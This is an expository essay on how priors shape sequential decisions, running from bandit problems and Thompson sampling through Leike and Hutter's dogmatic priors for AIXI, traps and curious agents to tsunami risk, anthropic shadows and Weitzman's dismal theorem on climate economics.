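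Kelly, in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, found the limiting policy as d approaches 1 for options that either succeed or fail and share a common prior. The agent picks whichever option has failed least often so far. An option that starts badly is tried again once the others have failed as many times, so it isn't abandoned for good. However, the rule also keeps returning to worse options. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, the first averages five trials per failure and the second two and a half, so about a third of all trials go to the worse option. For any fixed d below 1, the incomplete learning that Brezzi and Lai describe remains possible.

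### Forced exploration and its price

An agent that insists on learning can experiment more than its beliefs justify. One well-known way is Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is best. A farmer with p = 0.05 would have a 5% chance of planting the new variety each year until she tried it, which would take 20 years on average. She could also schedule one trial for a fixed date in the distant future. The table compares these policies in the first problem, where one trial season shows which variety is better. It lists total discounted harvests with d = 0.9.

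| Policy | If the new variety works | If it fails | Expected by a farmer with p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try in the first year | 10 | 4.5 | 4.78 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.72 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| Try in year 51 | 5.03 | 4.997 | 4.999 |

By postponing the trial, the farmer can make its expected loss as small as she likes and still be certain of learning the truth. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, Easley and Kiefer (1989) proved more generally that, however small a loss the agent will accept, some policy within that loss of the optimum lets it learn every identified parameter. They also showed that other policies equally close to the optimum can behave very differently in the long run. But a trial in year 51 has a small expected loss because the farmer hardly cares what happens after that, which also makes the trial nearly useless to her.

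With noisy harvests, one trial is not enough, and the farmer needs a schedule of trials that never ends. Suppose she plants the new variety in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That makes ten trials in the first 1,000 years, and the number grows without limit, so she will eventually learn the success rate. If the variety always fails, she loses 5 harvests out of 500 over those years, which would hardly matter if she cared equally about all years. With d = 0.9, the same schedule loses her about 1.7 of her 5 discounted harvests, because the trials are concentrated in the early years, which count most for her.

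This explains much of the disagreement about whether an agent should ever stop learning. Jacko distinguishes a school that follows Herbert Robbins from the schools that follow Donald Berry and Gittins. The Robbins school puts finding the better option in the long run first and rewards along the way second, while the others trade the two off. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* is closer to the first approach.

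That 2020 paper notes that greedy rules can leave learning incomplete and proves that the agent's posterior uncertainty falls to zero under its randomised rule.

### Wrong priors in recent work on bandits

An agent that is forced to explore still depends on its prior. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the posterior probability that it is best, so a farmer who gives a new variety a one-in-a-million chance of being better would wait a million years on average before trying it. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees for the method assume diffuse priors, under which every option gets enough trials. If the prior gives the best option too little chance of being best, the agent may explore it too rarely. In the worst combination of prior and environment, the average loss per period does not fall to zero. *Dynamic Decision-Making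 under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the method's behaviour as poorly understood when the agent's model is wrong, although its losses grow only logarithmically when the model is right.

An experiment in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) shows how sharp the boundary between a harmless and a harmful error can be. The algorithm is not Bayesian, but it uses old data much as a Bayesian uses a prior. It chooses between two options with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and has 500 earlier observations of each from a related problem. It adds 0.05 to the better option's earlier success rate, to allow for differences between the problems, and treats the result as a ceiling for that option.

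With a ceiling of 0.63 or 0.54, the algorithm's cumulative loss grew only logarithmically. The 0.54 ceiling is too low, but it is still above 0.5, so the better option still ranked first. With a ceiling of 0.45, the algorithm chose the worse option on almost every round, and the loss grew in proportion to time. The old data did less harm when it came from a policy designed to earn rewards, because that policy rarely chose the option that looked bad and so produced few misleading observations of it.

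A confident prior takes a long time to correct even when somebody forces the agent to experiment. Suppose the farmer's prior for the new variety is Beta(5, 45), which has a mean of 0.1 and the weight of 50 seasons of data, and the true success rate is 0.8. She would need 67 seasons of typical results before her estimate passed 0.5. The new variety would yield more on average than the old one in each of those seasons, but she initially expects it to lose her 0.4 of a harvest a year.

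*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) makes a similar calculation for clinical trials that search for the right dose. It derives a lower bound on how much a trial must explore when its prior is confidently wrong. Designers can compute this bound before treating the first patient, from the weight of the prior, the gap between doses and the confidence they require. One example of such a prior is a model fitted to the general population and applied to a patient who lacks DPD, an enzyme that breaks down certain chemotherapy drugs. The model has no information about the enzyme, so it is confidently wrong about that patient's dose. The paper also reports that a prior with relevant information cut the cumulative loss of Thompson sampling by a factor of 1.8 compared with an uninformed prior. Designers who discard every strong prior to avoid confident errors therefore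 also lose this improvement.

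## Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior: an agent that fears an irreversible penalty

The new wheat put only one season's harvest at risk, so a sufficiently patient farmer would have tried it. Patience stops helping when the agent thinks a trial might ruin it permanently. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this to construct priors that can make an ideal Bayesian learner stick to almost any policy, however bad. This happens even though the learner rules out no computable possibility and updates correctly.

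### AIXI

The learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every one that a computer program could simulate.

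AIXI's prior penalises complexity. If the shortest program for environment ν has K(ν) bits, ν gets a weight w(ν) of 2^−K(ν). AIXI's overall forecast is the weighted average, or mixture, of the forecasts of all the environments:

ξ(results | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(results | actions)

AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the mixture. No computer can compute this exactly, so theorists use AIXI as a standard of comparison.

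Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described the theory as parameter-free and argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The prior depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions about any computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee holds for an agent that also acts.

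### A penalty that never ends

Suppose a fisherman works in a lagoon and catches 0.4 of a boatload every day. In the open sea he would catch a full boatload every day, unless a village legend is true. According to the legend, anyone who leaves the lagoon will never catch another fish anywhere. The fisherman gives the legend a probability of h. If he stays, he gets 0.4 a day. If he leaves, he expects

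(1 − h) × 1 + h × 0 = 1 − h

a day, so he stays if h is above 0.6.

Suppose h is 0.7 and the legend is false. Every day in the lagoon brings 0.4 of a boatload, which is what he would expect whether the legend were true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so after 10,000 days the odds on the legend are still 7 to 3, and he is still losing 0.6 of a boatload a day.

The discount factor doesn't appear in this calculation because it scales the values of staying and leaving equally. The next table shows how much this depends on the penalty being permanent. It gives the lowest probability of the open sea being safe at which the fisherman will leave, if the penalty lasts a given number of days and he then goes back to catching 0.4.

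| Length of the penalty | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 | d = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.063 | 0.0066 | 0.0007 |
| 10 days | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.0066 |
| 100 days | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| For ever | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the possible improvement is smaller, a weaker fear is enough to deter him. If the open sea offered only 0.5 of a boatload, any h above 0.2 would keep him in the lagoon. If it offered 0.41, any h above about 0.024 would keep him there.

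### The theorem

Leike and Hutter generalised this to every policy that a program can carry out. A universal prior gives a positive probability to every environment on AIXI's list. They proved that for any such prior with mixture ξ, any computable policy π, and any ε > 0, there is another universal prior, the dogmatic prior, under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed π so far and π's expected reward under ξ is above ε.

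The proof constructs a penalty world. As long as the agent does what π would do, this world gives every result the same probability as the original mixture ξ does. Once the agent deviates, every reward from then on is 0. Because π is computable, the penalty world is already among the environments AIXI considers, and the dogmatic prior only gives it more weight. The prior weights the penalty world and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, so the penalty world's share is 1 / (1 + ε).

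Following π is then worth as much as it was under ξ, which is more than ε. Deviating is worth at most ε / (1 + ε), because rewards cannot exceed 1. With ε = 0.1, the penalty world has a share of 91%, so deviating is worth at most 0.091. The share stays at 91% while the agent conforms, for the same reason that the fisherman's h stays at 0.7.

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gave each environment its own penalty twin. The agent can then learn a great deal about how the world responds to π. It discards the environments that predict badly, but each remaining environment still has its twin, with the same relative weight as before.

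Under the condition on expected reward, the agent may deviate from π only if π starts to do so badly that the agent expects almost nothing from it and has little to lose. The fisherman with h = 0.7 would leave if his catch in the lagoon fell below 0.3. But a poor policy can still stay above a small ε. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI predicts a sequence of zeros and ones for a reward of 1 per correct digit. A dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would get half right.

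The dogmatic prior for ε = 0.01 corresponds to a programming language in which every ordinary program needs at most about seven extra bits. A single unpunished deviation would overcome that handicap, but the agent never deviates. One might require the new language to be easy to describe in some standard language, which would at least exclude dogmas about very complicated policies. Leike and Hutter reply that someone would still have to choose the standard language.

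Leike and Hutter admit that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, and their theorem gives no estimate of how much weight a more ordinary universal prior gives to penalty worlds. It does show that giving every computable world some prior probability isn't enough to make an agent find the best policy.

### Optimality and measures of intelligence

The result undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its expected discounted reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if its prior matches the one in the measure. Otherwise its score can be almost anything:

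- For any version of the measure, some AIXI with a different universal prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum.
- For any AIXI, some version of the measure gives it a score near 0 and gives other policies scores near 1. It is enough to put 99% of the weight on a world where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some version of the measure ranks it within a hair of the top.

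Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that responds identically to both until their actions first differ, then gives the policy a reward of 1 and the rival a reward of 0 at every step forever. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior.

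AIXI is still optimal in a narrower sense. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although others may do better in individual environments. But a dogmatic AIXI is also optimal in this sense when judged by its own prior, and so is the fisherman when judged by his.

### Accurate forecasts along one path

With any prior that gives the true environment positive probability, AIXI still learns the true value of the policy it follows. Leike proves that this happens with probability one, whatever the policy. The positive prior probability provides the absolute continuity that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging requires, so the agent's forecasts of everything it will experience under that policy converge to the true probabilities, and so do its estimates of future reward.

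This convergence covers only the policy the agent follows. The fisherman correctly expects 0.4 of a boatload a day from the lagoon, but he values the open sea at 0.3 when its true value is 1. More days in the lagoon cannot correct this error, because they produce no results from the open sea. He cannot learn h from his lagoon catches, just as the council cannot learn the opinions of residents who never returned its questionnaire, but he could learn it by sailing beyond the lagoon.

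### Traps

A trap is a state that the agent cannot leave, such as the legend's life without fish. Theorists call an environment ergodic if a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so an environment with a trap is non-ergodic. The problem arises even if the fisherman's real world has no traps, as long as he gives substantial weight to a world that has one.

When traps are real, an agent can learn the truth quickly and still gain nothing from it. Leike describes an example of Hutter's with two actions. In one world, the first action gives a reward of 0 forever and the second gives a reward of 1 forever. In the other world, the rewards are reversed. After one step the agent knows which world it is in, but it can't go back. No learning method can do well in both worlds, because an agent that chooses wrongly loses one unit of reward at every later step, and one that tosses a coin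 loses half a unit per step on average in either world.

This is why theorists who want a guarantee for every environment usually require only asymptotic optimality, meaning that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring too early.

### Thompson sampling

An agent can become asymptotically optimal by Thompson sampling, which extends from the options in a bandit problem to whole environments. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The interval between draws covers nearly all of the agent's discounted future reward.

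They proved that in every environment on the agent's list, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available from its current position tends to zero. The true environment's posterior probability doesn't tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and trying the policy that is best there.

The fisherman with h = 0.7 has a 30% chance on each draw of picking the world where the legend is false, in which case he sails out. With d = 0.9, the next 44 days hold 99% of the discounted value, so suppose he draws every 44 days. The table gives the average daily catch, with later days discounted.

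| Policy | If the legend is false | If the legend is true | Expected with h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lagoon | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leave at once | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The Thompson sampler always leaves eventually. If the legend is false, he escapes the dogma and catches a full boatload every day. If it is true, he never catches anything again, yet he still counts as asymptotically optimal because every action is now equally bad. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps and must explore them all, in case one contains hidden treasure.

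### Guarantees that assume no traps

Stronger guarantees are possible if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike cites a bound from Peter Auer and colleagues on regret, the reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy for the true environment. In ergodic environments with finitely many states, regret over t steps grows at most roughly in proportion to the square root of t, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. The bound is also proportional to the number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the environment contains a trap, that number is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

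Leike and colleagues use a weaker assumption, which they call recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy up to some time and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future rewards after the switch tends to zero as the switch gets later. In a recoverable environment, the average regret of Thompson sampling tends to zero, given mild conditions on discounting.

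With a constant discount factor, recoverability is a demanding assumption. If recovering from a mistake takes ten steps without reward, an agent with d = 0.9 loses about 65% of the value of its future, however late the mistake comes. If the agent's horizon grows over time, those ten steps account for a shrinking share of that value.

Even an ordinary Bayesian agent can do well if its prior rules out traps. Leike and Hutter note that the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal in the long run if the prior covers only ergodic environments whose next result depends only on the current state and action, and the horizon grows without limit. A dogmatic prior is impossible under these conditions because it needs worlds with permanent penalties. But an agent with this restricted prior gives every trap a probability of zero, so it would have no reason to avoid a real one.

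### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens without that assumption. They considered agents whose gap from the best available value tends to zero with probability one in every computable environment, and assumed that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. They proved that, with probability one, any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or eventually loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they call incapacitation.

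The proof depends on the opposite of the penalty world. If an agent has tried a computable course of action a hundred times without success, some computable environment matches everything seen so far but gives maximal rewards forever after the 101st attempt. An agent that stopped at a hundred would do badly there, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every attempt, so the agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often, including those that might destroy it. If each attempt carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of surviving 10,000.

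Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap tends to zero only on average over time. They count Thompson sampling among these agents, although Leike and colleagues had left open whether it belongs there. Their argument that Thompson sampling tries everything seems sound in cases like the fisherman's, where the agent is certain to leave the lagoon eventually.

From this point of view, the Bayesian agent's reluctance to explore looks more sensible. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring once it judges the risk no longer worthwhile. They recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

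That defence is fair when the fear has some basis, but it applies equally to the dogmatic agent, who has the same kind of reason for staying put. The agent can't tell from its own experience whether its fear is justified, because no one can observe whether the penalty is real until someone takes the risk.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. When it acts itself, it maximises expected reward under its posterior. The researchers prove that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring to it, provided Mentee's prior includes the mentor's true policy and its horizon stays bounded.

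If the legend is false, one trip beyond the lagoon with an experienced captain at the helm would reduce h to zero. If the captain never leaves the lagoon either, the fisherman is guaranteed only to eventually catch at least 0.4 of a boatload a day. If the captain is reckless and the legend is true, the fisherman loses everything, so he needs some reason to trust the captain before they set out.

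## Rare catastrophes and one-off decisions

Unlike the fisherman, who could not find out whether the legend was true without risking everything, a coastal town that fears tsunamis gets evidence every year without taking any risk, by seeing whether one came. But a year without a tsunami is only weak evidence that tsunamis are rarer than the town thought, so its prior can determine how it protects itself for thousands of years.

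### A thousand quiet years

Suppose a tsunami has the same unknown chance of striking in any year. After n years without one, an adviser with a Beta(a, b) prior puts the yearly chance at

a / (a + b + n)

Maintaining a sea wall costs 1 a year, and without the wall, a tsunami would cost the town 10,000. The wall is therefore worth maintaining as long as the estimated annual probability of a tsunami is above 1/10,000.

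| Adviser | Prior | Initial estimate | After 1,000 quiet years | Recommends the wall for about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 10,000 years |
| Moderate | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 5,000 years |
| Calm | Beta(0.01, 1) | 0.0099 | 0.00001 | 100 years |

All three estimates fall towards zero, and so do the differences between them. But as quiet years accumulate, the ratio of the anxious adviser's estimate to the calm one's rises from about 50 towards 1/0.01, or 100. The decision about the wall depends on this ratio, because the expected loss is a tiny probability multiplied by a huge loss.

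Either adviser could be making an expensive mistake. If the true chance is one in 5,000, the calm adviser gives up the wall after a century, even though a town without one loses an average of 2 a year. If the true chance is one in a million, the anxious adviser spends nearly 10,000 to avoid an expected loss of about 100. A thousand quiet years would do little to show which rate is correct, because the probability of such a run is 82% under the first and 99.9% under the second.

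The advisers' estimates converge much faster when disasters occur than in quiet years. If a tsunami strikes in year 1,001, the anxious adviser's estimate doubles to 0.002 and the calm adviser's rises a hundredfold to 0.001, so the ratio between them drops from 100 to 2. After ten tsunamis the estimates are within 10% of each other, but at a rate of one tsunami in 5,000 years, ten tsunamis take 50,000 years on average. After only one tsunami, the calm adviser's estimate would take about 100,000 more quiet years to return to 0.00001.

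### Beliefs after the 2008 financial crisis

Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2015), in *The Tail that Wags the Economy*, used this kind of lasting change to explain why the American economy did not return to its earlier trend after the financial crisis. They assumed that people estimate the chances of economic shocks from past data, and measured how much value American business capital unexpectedly gained or lost in each year since 1950. The changes were small in most years, but capital lost about 7% in 2008 and 16% in 2009. The estimated chance of losing more than 10% in a year was almost zero using data up to 2007, and about 2.5% using data up to 2009.

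The economists put these estimates into a model in which firms borrow and can go bankrupt. Long-run output in the model was 10.6% lower with the new beliefs than with the old ones. Actual output in 2014 was about 12% below its earlier trend. In a version of the model where people had known the true odds all along, investment boomed after the crisis and the economy recovered.

Output over a 30-year horizon was almost as low when Kozlowski and colleagues simulated the following years without further crises, because ordinary years contain so little information about extreme ones. One year in 60, or 1.7%, had a loss above 10%, and 30 more years without one would lower that only to 1.1%. The economists also extended the data back to 1890 by repeating the postwar series, with a crash as bad as 2008–09 placed in 1929–30. This made the effect of the later crisis only slightly smaller.

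Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the beliefs from the data, so their result is evidence more about how estimates behave than about what people believed. Option prices give some independent support. The probability they implied of a share return at least 30 points below average was 1.9 percentage points higher in 2010–15 than in 1990–2007, close to the model's rise of 1.6. The economists acknowledge that other market data, such as share prices and the interest firms pay, fit their explanation but do not distinguish it from others. The people in their model also use a smoothed histogram instead of Bayes' rule. Kozlowski and colleagues conjecture that Bayesians would react the same way if their prior allowed for fat tails and was uncertain about them. The calm adviser's reaction to one tsunami suggests that this is right.

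### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Some disasters, unlike the tsunamis in a town's records, would leave nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people who estimate the risk of such disasters from past frequencies will systematically underestimate it.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of being hit by a giant asteroid during some long period, and nine out of ten impacts kill everybody. On average, 500 planets escape, 50 are hit but keep their inhabitants, and 450 are left empty. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have a crater. Inhabitants who estimated the chance of an impact from that frequency would get 9% instead of 50%.

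Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this does not bias estimates from the historical record. A Bayesian calculation supports him. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet without a crater want to know whether the chance of an impact was 50% or 10%. The probability that their planet would be inhabited and have no crater is 50% on the first hypothesis and 90% on the second, so the evidence favours the safer hypothesis by 1.8 to 1. How deadly impacts are does not affect this ratio, because a planet that isn't hit keeps its inhabitants either way. An astronomer watching the planet from a safe distance would calculate the same ratio.

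The shadow appears only if the inhabitants take their survival for granted and ask how likely a clean record is among survivors. That probability is 91% on the first hypothesis and 99% on the second, so a clean record favors the second by only 1.09 to 1. If every impact killed everybody, a clean record would favor neither hypothesis. In the tsunami example, an anxious adviser who reasoned this way about a tsunami that kills everyone would still put the annual chance at 50% after surviving for a thousand years.

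The dispute is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence. One reason to doubt it is that nobody could have observed the alternative. Another is that, with enough planets, someone will find a clean record however great the danger is. But the inhabitants know that this particular planet survived, not just that some planet did, and its survival is much less likely if the danger is great. Thomas's side therefore seems stronger when the agent has a prior about one particular planet. The answer is less clear when agents must also reason about which of many observers they are. The dispute matters less where the evidence would survive the disaster, as lunar craters would survive an impact on Earth.

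### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The town knew how much damage a tsunami would do, but Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered disasters whose size is also uncertain. He found that no finite amount of data can limit their expected importance.

Let consumption be 1 today and C in the future, and let Y = ln C. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and economists often assume that its value, called marginal utility, is C^−η. The number η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The expected value of an extra unit in the future is then E[exp(−ηY)]. If Y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and a known standard deviation s, this is

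exp(η²s² / 2)

With η = 2, it is 1.02 for s = 0.1, 7.4 for s = 1 and about 66 million for s = 3. It grows extremely fast but is finite for every s.

Now suppose the agent has to learn s from n observations. Weitzman used a prior proportional to s^−k, where a larger k means less weight on large values of s. If v is the average squared deviation in the data, the posterior for s is proportional to s^−(n+k) × exp(−nv / (2s²)). The agent averages over it, so the expected value of an extra unit is proportional to

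∫ exp(η²s² / 2) × s^−(n+k) × exp(−nv / (2s²)) ds

For large s the last factor is nearly 1. The first factor, an exponential, then grows faster than any power of s shrinks, so the integral is infinite. A million observations change the power to roughly s^−1,000,000, but the integral is still infinite because, for large enough s, the exponential grows faster than that power shrinks.

The same thing shows up in the agent's forecast of Y. Because s is uncertain, the forecast is a Student's t-distribution, whose tails are fat, meaning they shrink slowly. More data bring the middle of the forecast closer to a normal curve, but the far tails remain fat after any finite sample. Weitzman proved a similar result for many other distributions and called it the dismal theorem.

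A different prior can make the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the prior. Suppose η = 2 and the agent uses a half-normal prior for s. The integral is finite if the prior's scale is below 0.5 and infinite if it is above 0.5, however many observations the agent has. Weitzman makes the same general point about priors with thinner tails, under which the answer can be arbitrarily large and depends critically on what the agent assumed before seeing the data.

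### A floor under consumption

Weitzman got a finite answer, and avoided concluding that society should spend everything it has, by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor. He based the floor on the value people put on their lives. If a person would want 10% more consumption to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, the value of a life is about 100 times yearly consumption, and with η = 2 the floor is about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thought the value for civilisation as a whole was presumably much higher. If it is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1%.

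The choice between these values has a large effect. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a disaster that ends all life. In Weitzman's calculation, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove that chance if the value is 1,000. The same formula gives 33% if the value is 100.

Enough data would make the exact level of any fixed floor unimportant. Suppose the agent has ten observations, k = 1, and a typical deviation of 0.1. With a floor of 1% of present consumption, the expected value of an extra unit is about 1.03, almost the same as if s were known. The floor would have to be about a trillionth of present consumption for the expected value to exceed 5,000. The theorem is therefore harmless in practice for well-measured quantities. Weitzman argues that climate change is different because nobody has observed anything resembling the extreme cases.

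### Nordhaus's and Pindyck's objections

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, doubted that the theorem applied widely. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected that marginal utility without an upper limit leads to absurd choices. Society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact were one in 10^1,000,000. He also pointed out that the theorem does not include any policy. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, the harm they would do, however great, does not affect which policy is best.

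Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed the effect of putting an upper limit on marginal utility. In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of T, both with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of warming above 10°C is 4.1% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.7% under the thin-tailed one. The table applies his formulas with η = 2, assuming that marginal utility stops rising once consumption reaches the floor.

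| Floor, as a share of present consumption | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| None | 13.0 | infinite |

With a high floor, the thin-tailed distribution supports cutting emissions more strongly than the fat-tailed one, because it gives more probability to moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck concludes that the right policy does not depend only on whether the tail is fat or thin. He is right, and he and Nordhaus are also right that the infinity comes from an unrealistic assumption about utility. But the fat-tailed column also supports Weitzman's main point. Though the answer is finite with any floor, it changes by a factor of nearly five between the floors that correspond to his two values of life, and we cannot determine which floor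 to use from observations of past climates.

Nordhaus also tried to narrow the uncertainty with data. Ice cores show that temperature and carbon dioxide have risen and fallen together for 400,000 years. Because warming itself releases carbon dioxide, this correlation exaggerates how much warming carbon dioxide causes and therefore gives an upper limit on it. Nordhaus put the limit at about 11°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide and suggested ignoring values above about 12°C.

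Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage, and Pindyck's figures illustrate this. Warming of 10°C would cost 19% of consumption under Nordhaus's model and 91% under Pindyck's formula. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption would then be worth 1.5 times as much as today in the first case and 121 times as much in the second. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman complained that economists choose familiar, convenient damage formulas for small temperature changes and then extend them to catastrophic ones.

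Even if the expected loss is finite, a large part of it may come from unlikely outcomes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls outcomes with a probability below 5% "extremely unlikely". In *Why Extremely Unlikely Climate Events Matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes around half of the expected welfare loss from climate change, or more, to such outcomes. He adds that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely in this sense. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concludes that no universal rule determines when cost–benefit analysis applies.

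### Choosing once

Some choices can be made only once, whereas the farmer could plant the untested wheat again next year and the town could reconsider its wall. As with the traps that Leike and Hutter's agent feared, an agent that makes such a choice wrongly may discover its mistake too late to benefit from the knowledge. It must therefore rely on evidence from other cases, and how much weight it gives them depends on how similar it thinks they are to its own.

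Suppose a council must decide whether to build a dam of a new design on soft rock. Of 1,000 older dams on all kinds of rock, 10 have failed. Of 20 dams on soft rock, 2 have failed. With a uniform prior on each failure rate, the council's estimate is 1.1% if the new dam resembles the 1,000 and 13.6% if it resembles the 20. The council should build only if the chance of failure is below 5%. An engineer who is 80% sure that the larger group is the right comparison gets 3.6% and recommends building. A colleague who is 60% sure gets 6.1% and recommends against it.

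More records of old dams would make the estimates of both failure rates more precise, but they would not show which group the new dam belongs to. Watching the dam after it is built would provide evidence about that, but the valley would already be flooded.

The dispute over climate change involves several judgements of this kind. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 7°C. Nordhaus objected in his first critique, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), and Weitzman replied that the studies were closer to rival models than to repeated measurements of one quantity.

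As a simplified example, suppose all 22 studies estimate 3°C with a standard error of 1.5°C. If they are independent measurements of the same quantity, the combined standard error is 0.32°C, and the chance of more than 4.5°C is about one in a million. If they are rival models that share the same weaknesses, the standard error stays at 1.5°C and the chance is 16%.

To find comparable disasters, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and commodity prices caused most of the worst falls. In his simplified version of the theorem, expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least 1 plus a number that measures how thin the tail is. For all falls of more than about 15%, that number was 4.2, so η would have to be above 5. He judged the tail too thin for the theorem to apply.

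But for falls of more than 70%, his estimate was only 2.4, with a wide margin of error, so an η of 3.4 would be enough, which is within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives. The most extreme of these falls were all in Liberia, and we cannot learn from output data whether they are similar enough to what would happen on a much warmer planet to be evidence about it.

Weitzman compared climate change with the risks from asteroids and genetically modified crops. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to establish that the chance of a large impact is very small. For genetically modified crops, he thought a general argument could replace direct experience. Natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, so a crop bred for human tastes is unlikely to displace wild plants. He found no comparable data or argument for climate change, which he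 called a "first-ever planetary experiment". He described this comparison as perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

Agents can sometimes improve a one-off decision by waiting for evidence. The council could wait until other councils have built dams of the new design on soft rock. The case for waiting is harder to judge for climate change. Pindyck points out that emissions are partly irreversible because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favours acting early, but that spending on cutting emissions is also partly irreversible, which favours waiting. Weitzman adds that warming is slow enough to leave time to learn, but that the climate takes centuries to respond fully, so much of the damage may already be unavoidable when the evidence arrives.

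## Updating and updateless agents with the same prior

The farmer, the fisherman and the council with its dam all act on their posteriors. An updateless agent with the same prior would make the same choices and the same mistakes, because in problems like theirs the best policy under the prior is to update and then act on the posterior. The two kinds of agent differ only when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

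### Why they usually agree

An updateless agent ranks policies by their expected utility under its prior. For a policy π, which gives an act π(o) for every observation o, this is

EU(π) = Σ_H Σ_o P(H) × P(o | H) × U(H, o, π)

Here H ranges over the hypotheses, and U(H, o, π) is the payoff if H is true, the agent observes o and its policy is π. In most problems the policy affects this payoff only through π(o), the act that the agent really takes, so we can write the payoff as u(H, π(o)). Since P(H) × P(o | H) equals P(o) × P(H | o), we can then regroup the sum by observation:

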